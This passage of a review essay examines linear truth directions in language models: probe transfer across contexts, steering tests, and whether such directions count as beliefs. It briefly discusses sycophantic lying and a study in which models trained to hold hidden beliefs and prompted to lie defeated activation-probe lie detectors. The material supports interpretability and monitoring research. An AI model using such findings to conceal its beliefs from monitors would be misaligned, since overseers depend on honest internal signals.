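A steering test can also succeed for the wrong reason, because any large change to an activation may disturb the output. The usual control is to steer with a random direction of the same length. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which tries to change the language a model writes in, draws its random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, where they are almost always nearly perpendicular to the direction being tested. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used this control for a correctness direction in Qwen2-7B. Moving from the most negative to the most positive steering strength had a total effect of 9.1 percentage points on 617 new questions, compared with −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for a perpendicular one.

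Random directions are a fairly weak control, though. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* measured how strongly a model's next-token predictions respond to a small step along a direction. The response was 90% stronger for difference-of-means directions for 50 varied concepts than for random directions. A formality direction might therefore outperform a random one on a truth test, so a direction for an unrelated concept is a stricter control.

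A truth direction should raise the probability of a correct answer more than it raises the probability of an unrelated word. If the model answers "TRUE" or "FALSE", the direction may only be promoting the word "TRUE", which researchers can check by swapping the meanings of the labels. They should also compare directions at strengths that cause equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did with neutral text, because otherwise the most disruptive direction may seem the most effective.

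### From cities to Spanish translations

Marks and Tegmark tested all their directions on statements about Spanish words. Each prompt contained two labelled examples, a new statement and the words "This statement is:". They added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the new statement if it was false, and subtracted it if the statement was true.

Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE". D_true and D_false are its values for true and false statements without steering, and D*_false is its value for false statements after adding the direction. The normalised indirect effect is:

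(D*_false − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. For example, if D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and steering raises D for the false statements to 0.59, the effect is 1.19/1.4 = 0.85. The formula for making the model label true statements "FALSE" swaps the two classes.

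| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
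| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The city results are good evidence that a direction can change behaviour across contexts, at least for one new topic. They also show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its direction steers the model. The three methods gave probes with very similar accuracies on the Spanish translations, but in LLaMA-2-13B the difference-of-means direction had a much larger effect than the other two.

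Part of this gap may come from Marks and Tegmark's scaling rule, which makes each vector just long enough that adding it to the average false statement gives the probe score of the average true one. If a logistic regression direction has a cosine of ρ with the difference of means Δ, this rule gives it a length of ρ|Δ|, and only ρ²|Δ| of that lies along Δ. With a cosine of 0.5, the shift along Δ is only a quarter of what steering with the difference of means would produce. But Sadeghi and Becker found that the difference of means also outperformed the best probe when side effects were equal, so scaling probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

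Adding "smaller than" statements made the number probes more accurate on the Spanish translations but reduced the steering effect in the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.71 to 0.26. The additive model may explain this drop. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the two number templates separate true from false in opposite directions, so d is longer than s. "Larger than" statements alone give the vector 2(s + d), while both templates together give 2s, which is shorter. Both vectors contain 2s, so the longer one's extra effect would have to come from d, even though d makes classification worse. In the 70-billion-parameter model, where the two templates agree, adding the second one made almost no difference.

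The direction from likely and unlikely text classified badly, yet its difference-of-means version steered the model's answers from false toward true with an effect of 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish translations. If the model partly judges these statements by how probable they are, making a statement seem more probable will also make the model more likely to label it "TRUE". Repeating the test on negated translations, where the correlation is negative, would help distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction. A steering test in a single new context can have the same confounds as a classification test.

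### Steering with general and domain-specific directions

Ying and colleagues compared the general and domain-specific directions that they had extracted with nullspace projection. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then steered at layer 15 and measured the change in this quantity:

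log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93.

The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11 for the tenth of questions on which it was most confident) and minimal when it favoured the wrong one. Steering with domain-specific directions therefore mostly strengthened answers that were already right, by lowering the probability of the wrong answer rather than raising that of the correct one.

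The general direction may be readable from the activations but play no part in how the model produces true answers. Ying and colleagues' suggestion that it may be a sum of domain-specific directions doesn't explain this well, because a sum of effective directions should also be effective. For example, if 14 directions of length 1 are at right angles, each raises the measure by 0.05, and their effects add up, then their sum, scaled to length 1, should raise it by 14 × 0.05/√14 ≈ 0.19. The general direction also made answers consistently worse, so it does have some effect on the model's behaviour.

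The other interpretation is that the general direction does worse on a factual test because it also contains sycophancy. Ying and colleagues trained it to detect both factual falsehood and sycophantic lying, and the part related to sycophancy may interfere with factual recall. This interpretation fits the data better, because the sycophancy-specific direction harmed factual answers even more than the general one did. Testing whether the general direction reduces sycophantic lying would help decide between the two.

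The extraction method may also matter, because nullspace projection produces filters, which often steer poorly. Ying and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that this general direction steers poorly, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use what the domains share. Steering with a difference of means computed over the same domains would be a better test of that.

### Why the same vector can work in one context and fail in another

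*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* explains the variation between contexts by approximating the effect of a small steering step as a product:

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

The concept's probability, q, is the total probability that the model gives to words expressing the concept.

- Capacity is how much the step changes the model's scores for possible next tokens, whether or not they relate to the concept.
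- Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)). It is 0.5 when q is one half but only about 0.01 when q is 0.0001, so it is hard to promote a concept that the model has almost no reason to mention.
- Alignment is the correlation between the changes in the tokens' scores and whether each token expresses the concept. If it is negative, the step suppresses the concept.

In most of the four models tested, the most effective directions for the same concept in different contexts had cosine similarities below 0.2, and in early layers they were nearly perpendicular. This fits the earlier finding that directions kept only 10% to 40% of their alignment when moved to another context.

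A general direction may still be useful when vectors from different contexts have low cosines with each other. In the earlier averaging example, these cosines were also only 0.2, but s had a cosine of 0.45 with each vector, so it could have some effect in every context.

The paper also tested ordinary difference-of-means directions on 16,000 passages of web text, comparing cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. A vector averaged over many examples can therefore still suppress its own concept in some contexts, although such reversals aren't typical, since these groups contain the extremes by design.

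Even within a single prompt, the effect of adding a direction depends on the token where it is added. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the predicted effect of adding a direction for "green" was 3.2 times as large at the earlier word "green" as at the last token. The last token had more capacity, but the direction's alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

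These results concern concepts that particular words express, so they may not apply directly to truth, which can affect almost any word. But *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found a similar problem with a direction for factuality. In simple contexts, adding this direction made a model more likely to answer "yes" to every question. On questions about consciousness, the effect was similar in an empty prompt and after a full conversation. In other cases, adding the direction had opposite effects in different contexts, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

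Adarsh and colleagues report more encouraging results for truth. Steering along differences of means switched a model's "True" and "False" labels in almost all cases, both with and without added text before the statement. Qwen was an exception on most datasets. But if each setting has its own vector, these high rates don't show that either vector would work in the other setting.

### Comparing a correct answer with a random one

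Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a test that doesn't rely on the words "TRUE" and "FALSE". They cut a statement off just before the part that makes it true, as in "The city of Riga is in", and steer the activation at the last token. They then measure how this changes the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending with the same number of tokens.

They do this once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. Let C₊ and C₋ be the resulting changes for the correct ending, and R₊ and R₋ those for the random one. The difference-in-differences is:

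(C₊ − C₋) − (R₊ − R₋)

Suppose adding the direction raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and that of the random ending by 0.2, while subtracting it lowers them by 0.4 and 0.1. The score is (0.5 + 0.4) − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6. A direction that changes all endings equally scores zero, as does a disturbance that has the same effect whether the direction is added or subtracted.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divide this number by the residual standard deviation and take its absolute value. They call the result the normalised interaction effect, which differs from Marks and Tegmark's normalised indirect effect. The table shows the results for 16 models and three subjects at the stronger of two doses.

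| Direction | Normalised interaction effect | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine, last token | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| Truth direction fitted alongside polarity | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, all tokens | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

Several truth directions affected correct answers more than random ones. But the measure takes an absolute value, so a direction that makes the correct answer less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. A direction for confidence could also score well, since it might strengthen whichever ending the model already gives the higher probability. And each direction was tested on the subject it came from, so the experiment measures whether the effect is specific to correct answers, not whether it carries over to new subjects.

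The low score for the difference of means seems to contradict its success elsewhere. One possible reason is that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad matched the steering strength to the spread of each probe's scores rather than to its side effects, so the four vectors may have disturbed the model by very different amounts. The third row also differs slightly from the general direction in *Truth is universal*, because it comes from predicting truth labels from activations (a filter) rather than activations from truth labels (a pattern). The experiment is therefore good evidence that some filters can steer, but weak evidence that they steer better than the difference of means.

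### Why behaviour doesn't identify a unique direction

Even if steering works, it doesn't prove that the vector is the model's own representation of the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors have the same effect. For a small step v, the change in the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the scores' sensitivities to each coordinate of the activation. If v₀ is a vector that later layers ignore, so that Jv₀ = 0, then:

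J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding v therefore has the same effect as adding v + v₀, however long v₀ is. In the example at the start of this section, adding (1, 0), (1, 5) or (1, −5) would change the output in the same way. But these vectors would rank statements differently if used as probes, because (1, 5) gives true statements a score of 6 and (1, −5) gives them −4.

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. When they added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and had other models score the resulting text, the scores changed by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They also compared each difference-of-means vector with the first principal component of the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, these two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but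 the scores of the text they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

The experiments are less conclusive than the algebra, because similar scores for the text could also mean that neither vector had much effect or that the scoring models missed the differences. The perpendicular vectors did change the model's output scores considerably. For truthfulness in Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector moved them by 118 units, compared with 113 for the original steering vector.

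Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate that only 57 to 139 dimensions of the activations vary appreciably, and they treat the rest as having no effect on meaning. But they used only 200 prompts, which can't reveal more than 200 dimensions of variation. And pushing the activations along a direction in which they rarely vary could still have a large effect, as the paper partly acknowledges.

The argument also depends on the context, because J changes between prompts. A vector v₀ that has no effect on later layers in one prompt may affect them in another, so v and v + v₀ are interchangeable everywhere only if v₀ has no effect in any context. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* found that Llama-3.1-8B's sensitivity was concentrated in about 47 directions for a typical activation, and that these directions varied between contexts. If they didn't overlap, it would take about 87 contexts to cover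 all 4,096 dimensions. Testing a vector in many contexts therefore does more to narrow down which directions could explain its effects than testing it repeatedly in one context, which may leave thousands of dimensions undetermined.

### Choosing directions for monitoring and steering

Someone who only wants to monitor a model doesn't need a direction that steers it. A probe can be useful even if it detects a side effect of the computation, as long as that side effect accompanies the concept in the contexts where the probe will run. The most important test for monitoring is therefore classification in new contexts. However, a probe that detects a false answer may offer no way to correct it, so *Detection Without Correction* recommends pairing detection with other responses, such as declining to answer or looking up the information.

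A steering direction needs testing in each kind of context where it will be used, even if it is a difference of means. The tests should count how often steering has the opposite of the intended effect, because an average can hide these cases. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steering had the opposite effect on 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs even for the six behaviours that were easiest to steer.

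*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* proposes a compromise, called a causal probe, for cases where one direction must both classify and steer. This is a linear probe restricted to the directions to which the model's output is most sensitive, averaged over the concept's training examples. With 128 directions, the median steering score was 17% to 118% higher than for ordinary probes, depending on the model, while median classification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. But causal probes often steered only about as well as the difference of means. If a system can store two vectors, it is simpler to use a trained probe to detect the concept and a difference of means to steer it.

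## What failed transfer says about a single belief representation

Some researchers treat the score along a truth direction as the model's degree of belief. This suggests that the model has one internal variable for whether it takes a claim to be true, and that it sets and uses this variable in the same way whether the claim is about cities, arithmetic or the user's mistake. The claim that some direction separates true from false statements in every context is weaker, because such a direction could combine several variables or track something that only correlates with truth, and later layers could ignore it.

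A belief probe and a truth probe should also give different results when the model is mistaken. If a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, a belief probe should score "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as true, while a perfect truth probe should score it as false. Most experiments use statements about which the model's beliefs are very likely correct, so the two kinds of probe would do equally well.

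### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training data can't fully solve this problem, because researchers can only use sentences they can label with confidence. That excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Nearly all the true sentences that remain are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and socially acceptable to assert. Adding negated sentences stops a probe from relying on the absence of "not", but it can still rely on these other properties. If some labels are wrong, a probe for "appears in textbooks" might even score higher than a probe for truth.

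Requiring consistent answers doesn't isolate truth either. For any property P, these two probabilities add up to 1:

Pr(the statement is true and has P) + Pr(the statement is false or lacks P) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" therefore passes the same consistency test as a probe for truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied contrast-consistent search to statements and their negations, the loss at layer 56 was only 0.003, but accuracy was 57%. The probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, so it had mostly learned to detect negation, even though normalisation was supposed to hide negation from the probe.

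They add that even an accurate probe's output may not match what the model believes. Suppose a woman's uncle is always wrong about the stock market, and she forecasts it well by reversing his predictions. Her forecasts depend entirely on what he says, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe is likewise trained to be accurate, so researchers also need to know how the model uses the information the probe reads.

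### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) later turned their objections into four standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets these standards.

| Standard | What it requires | Example of evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The scores are mostly right on claims the model should know | "Paris is the capital of France" scores as true and "Rome is the capital of France" as false |
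| Coherence | The scores fit together logically and survive rephrasing | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same score |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the scores works across subjects | A probe fitted to the locations of cities also works on the sizes of numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief | Pushing "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain |

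A belief representation only has to be accurate on suitable claims. Someone interpreting an unknown language would start by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. The other standards, especially uniformity, matter more for judging failed transfer. If a model used the same line in activation space for two subjects but reversed its direction for one, Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two different schemes. A model that tracked truth differently for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief representation.

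Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, because reading a model's beliefs on a new subject requires knowing where to look. It doesn't require a single direction at a single layer. A representation could still be highly uniform if the truth of simple statements were readable at one layer and the truth of conjunctions at a later one, as long as a rule predicted which layer to use. A uniform representation could also be curved, in which case linear probes could transfer badly between parts of it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a model's estimates lay along smooth, curved surfaces in a small task where it inferred the mean and spread of a distribution.

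Marks and Tegmark found that affirmative and negated city sentences can have different truth directions. Herrmann and Levinstein saw this as weak evidence against uniformity, one of their standards for a belief representation. If no representation met these standards, they think it would be unhelpful, or at least much less helpful, to describe language models as having beliefs.

### From failed transfer to separate representations

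The argument against a single belief representation usually has this form:

1. If the model had a single belief representation, a probe trained in one context would find it.
2. A probe that had found it would also work in other contexts.
3. The probe doesn't work in other contexts.
4. Therefore, the model has no single belief representation.

Ying and colleagues call this inference flawed because researchers may have failed to find the general direction. The additive model shows why step 1 is unsafe, since data from one context determine s + d(c) but not s. Transfer can also depend on the layer. If Poulis and colleagues had tested only layers 4 to 10, they would have concluded that affirmative and negated sentences have opposite truth directions, but the same kind of probe transferred well a few layers later.

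Step 2 can also fail because the model is wrong about the new statements, hasn't worked out the answer by that layer, or represents truth less strongly in unfamiliar wording. In each case, the model could still be using the same variable for the new subject.

The clearest counterexamples are models in which probes miss a belief that other evidence supports. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs, then verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to new tasks. When models were prompted to lie, two kinds of activation probe had worked better on more capable models, but both did much worse on the trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning still achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though this comparison favours reading the reasoning because Cooney selected beliefs that were visible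 there. The probes' failure shows that they are unreliable lie detectors, but not that the models lacked the beliefs.

Failed transfer is still some evidence for separate representations. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe trained on one dataset would fail to transfer 90% of the time if the representations were separate and 60% of the time if they were shared. A failure would multiply the odds of separate representations by only 1.5, raising a 50% probability to 60%. Now suppose researchers also trained on many other contexts, tried several layers and estimators, and checked that the model knew the answers. If transfer would then fail only 10% of the time with a shared representation, and still 90% of the time with separate ones, a failure would multiply the odds by 9, raising a 50% probability to 90%. Most published failures are closer to the first case.

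### From a joint direction to a single representation

Even if a probe works across contexts, the model may not have a single belief representation. A probe trained jointly on several domains, like that of Ying and colleagues, may have found a sum of domain-specific directions.

Kretschmar raised a similar possibility about the general truth direction in an online discussion of *Truth is universal*. The direction might combine narrower features rather than being an elementary feature, meaning one that the model uses as a unit. One of these narrower features could be "is true and at the end of a sentence". Another could be the exclusive-or of "is true" and "is in French", which matches truth in English text but reverses it in French.

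Bürger agreed that he and his co-authors couldn't rule this out, because they couldn't test every possible change of context. But he pointed out that a direction estimated from simple statements, all ending in a full stop, had worked reasonably well with other endings and in realistic scenarios. He thought the realistic scenarios were a particularly large change. He also wasn't sure that elementary features exist.

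These tests rule out some combinations but not others. If the direction consisted only of "is true and ends in a full stop", it would stop working when an exclamation mark replaced the full stop. But if it were an equal mixture of that feature and a more general one, the gap between true and false statements would halve, and the probe might still rank them well.

However, a direction can be a sum of other features and still serve as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards allow this as long as the model uses the sum. To test whether it does, researchers could increase one domain's part of the joint direction and decrease another's by an amount that leaves the joint score unchanged. The output should stay the same if later layers use only the sum, and change if they use the parts separately.

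Ying and colleagues' steering results don't settle the question, because the general direction's sycophancy component could explain why it made factual answers worse.

### How probe scores respond to premises

A belief should also respond sensibly to other beliefs. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a probe's score for a conclusion changes appropriately when a premise comes before it. One dataset uses descriptions of pictures that the model can't see. The prompt might state that the description "Four children are playing in some water" is correct, then give the conclusion "The children are wet". The other dataset uses school science questions, with premises such as New York being in the northern hemisphere.

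The researchers also changed "correct" to "incorrect" in the premise, replaced the premise with an unrelated one or random characters, or removed it. The table shows average scores from difference-of-means probes for Llama-2-7B, trained on examples with affirmed premises, at the most accurate layer for each dataset.

| Premise | Score for the conclusion, science | Score for the conclusion, pictures |
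|---|---|---|
| Supports the conclusion, stated to be correct | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Supports the conclusion, stated to be incorrect | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Contradicts the conclusion, stated to be incorrect | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Contradicts the conclusion, stated to be correct | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The scores moved in the right direction when the prompt affirmed the premise. They also did so for probes trained without any premises, though the changes were smaller (0.71 and 0.31 on the science questions). Schouten and colleagues found that, at every layer, the premises affected the scores of any probe that did better than chance. The scores therefore seem to measure whether a claim is true given the preceding text, rather than whether the model would treat the claim as true without that text.

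The model could coherently treat a denied premise by accepting the denial, or by ignoring it and relying on what it learned in training. Ignoring the denial makes more sense for science, where the model may have learned that New York is in the northern hemisphere. Yet the denial had a large effect on the science scores and little effect on the picture scores, even though the model had no other information about the pictures. A score of 0.79 seems too high for a denied description, even if the description may still be nearly right (perhaps there were only three children). Part of the score may reflect the association between "water" and "wet", which the denial doesn't change.

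Irrelevant text also affected the scores. For the probes in the table, random characters had about half the effect of the real premise, and unrelated premises had 0.61 times its effect on science and 0.73 times on pictures. For probes trained without premises, irrelevant text often had about as large an effect as the real premise. These figures ignore the direction of each change, so they include fluctuations that would cancel if the signed changes were averaged. Even so, a coherent belief about the children shouldn't depend on random characters.

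Schouten and colleagues tested whether the direction plays a part in the inference by moving the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. They then measured the conclusion's score along the same direction. Scores fell for conclusions that the premises supported and rose for those the premises contradicted. The largest change was about ten percentage points.

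The shifts for the two kinds of conclusion had opposite signs, whereas both kinds would have moved towards "false" if the model had simply copied the premise's shift. This suggests that the model combines the premise's position along the direction with how the premise bears on the conclusion, as it should if the direction represents belief. But the effect is small, and the experiment measured another probe score rather than the text the model then wrote.

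### A truth direction learned from text statistics

A truth direction can also arise in a model so simple that most people wouldn't say it has beliefs. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained small models on sequences of two subject-attribute pairs, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes were correct in a fraction ρ of the sequences and random in the rest. "Correct" meant only that the attribute usually accompanied that subject in the training data.

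A wrong first attribute is a sign that the second will be random too, so detecting it improves prediction. With a very large number of possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading saves the model this many bits when it predicts the second attribute:

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are correct, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The simplest version of the model has one layer, which attends equally to the subject and the attribute. The subject contributes its usual attribute and subtracts itself, while the attribute contributes its usual subject and subtracts itself. If the subject and attribute match, these contributions cancel. If they don't match, the sum has length 2, assuming the four vectors each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

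The model then rescales the whole activation to a fixed length. Suppose the rest of the activation also has length 1 and is at right angles to these parts. Rescaling the whole activation to length 1 leaves the rest at length 1 for a true pair but shrinks it to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 for a false one. A linear probe can detect this difference, and the model also uses it, because the rescaling makes its next prediction more confident after a true pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate true from false pairs in this model without the rescaling.

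When all the parameters of a one-layer model were trained on data in which 99% of the sequences were correct, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences went through the same two phases. Each learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiments don't show whether different subjects would share a truth direction.

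The same pressure is less clearly present in natural text. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so a merger that fell through would be labeled "false" even in an accurate report.

More direct evidence comes from a large model, Llama 3 8B, in which the correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the truth direction at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable again, even after false sentences.

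The truth direction in the small model reflects whether the text matches what the model has memorised. The memorised link between Churchill and "British" is closer to what we ordinarily call a belief, and it stays in the weights when the model reads a false sentence. The direction represents something more like "this text is reliable", so it can classify statements accurately and influence predictions without being a record of the model's beliefs. If a misconception were more common in the training data than the correct answer, the direction would mark the misconception as true.

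A system trained only to predict text could still have beliefs because, as Levinstein and Herrmann argue, its training goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction rather than for knowing the truth, but knowing the truth often helped them reproduce. The small model supports this argument, since it learned to distinguish true from false just by being trained to predict the next token.

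### One representation, several or none

The best evidence for a single representation is transfer between statements with little in common, such as from equations to facts about cities, and Schouten and colleagues' intervention. Behaviour offers some indirect support. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 different questions about each case, covering probabilities, decisions and bets. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder inferred one number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

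For the most capable models, these predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, and adding a second number didn't detectably improve them. The rule linking the number to decisions also held in areas not used to fit it. This is a behavioural counterpart of uniformity, but several internal variables that usually match could produce the same behaviour. Less capable models were much less predictable, and most of the probing experiments used small models.

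The evidence for several representations is the partly separate directions that Ying and colleagues found, and the weak transfer between plain facts and sycophantic lying. Results in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) also suggest that two states could have the same probe score but differ in how easily new evidence would change them. The paper counts two states as the same belief only if they give the same answers now and respond the same way to new evidence. A list of 64 observations and a summary of their totals should therefore produce the same belief. But in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary counted as much as a few dozen listed observations, whether it reported 8 observations or 64.

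The strongest reason to stop calling these directions beliefs is that the word implies more than the experiments have shown. A direction may track the reliability of the text, respond to random characters and fail to guide what the model does. But Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that attributing beliefs to capable models helps to predict their behaviour. It would therefore be reasonable to keep "belief" for patterns in a model's behaviour and to call the direction a truth direction until it meets the other standards.

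Some experiments could distinguish one representation from several.

| Experiment | Expected with one representation | Expected with several |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on every domain except one, then test it on that one | It works | It fails if the domain has its own representation |
| Move a premise along a direction found in another domain, then measure the model's conclusion | The conclusion changes appropriately | The conclusion changes little |
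| Change two domains' parts of the joint direction in opposite ways, keeping the joint score constant | The output stays the same | The output changes |

Even a single representation might track what is commonly written rather than what the model takes to be true. Researchers could test this by training a model to accept a false claim that most text contradicts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning implanted facts that behaved much like genuine knowledge, although those that contradicted basic facts were brittle. If a direction estimated before the fine-tuning scored the implanted claim as true afterward, and moving the claim's representation along that direction changed the model's inferences and decisions as well as its answers, researchers would have a much better reason to call it a belief representation.
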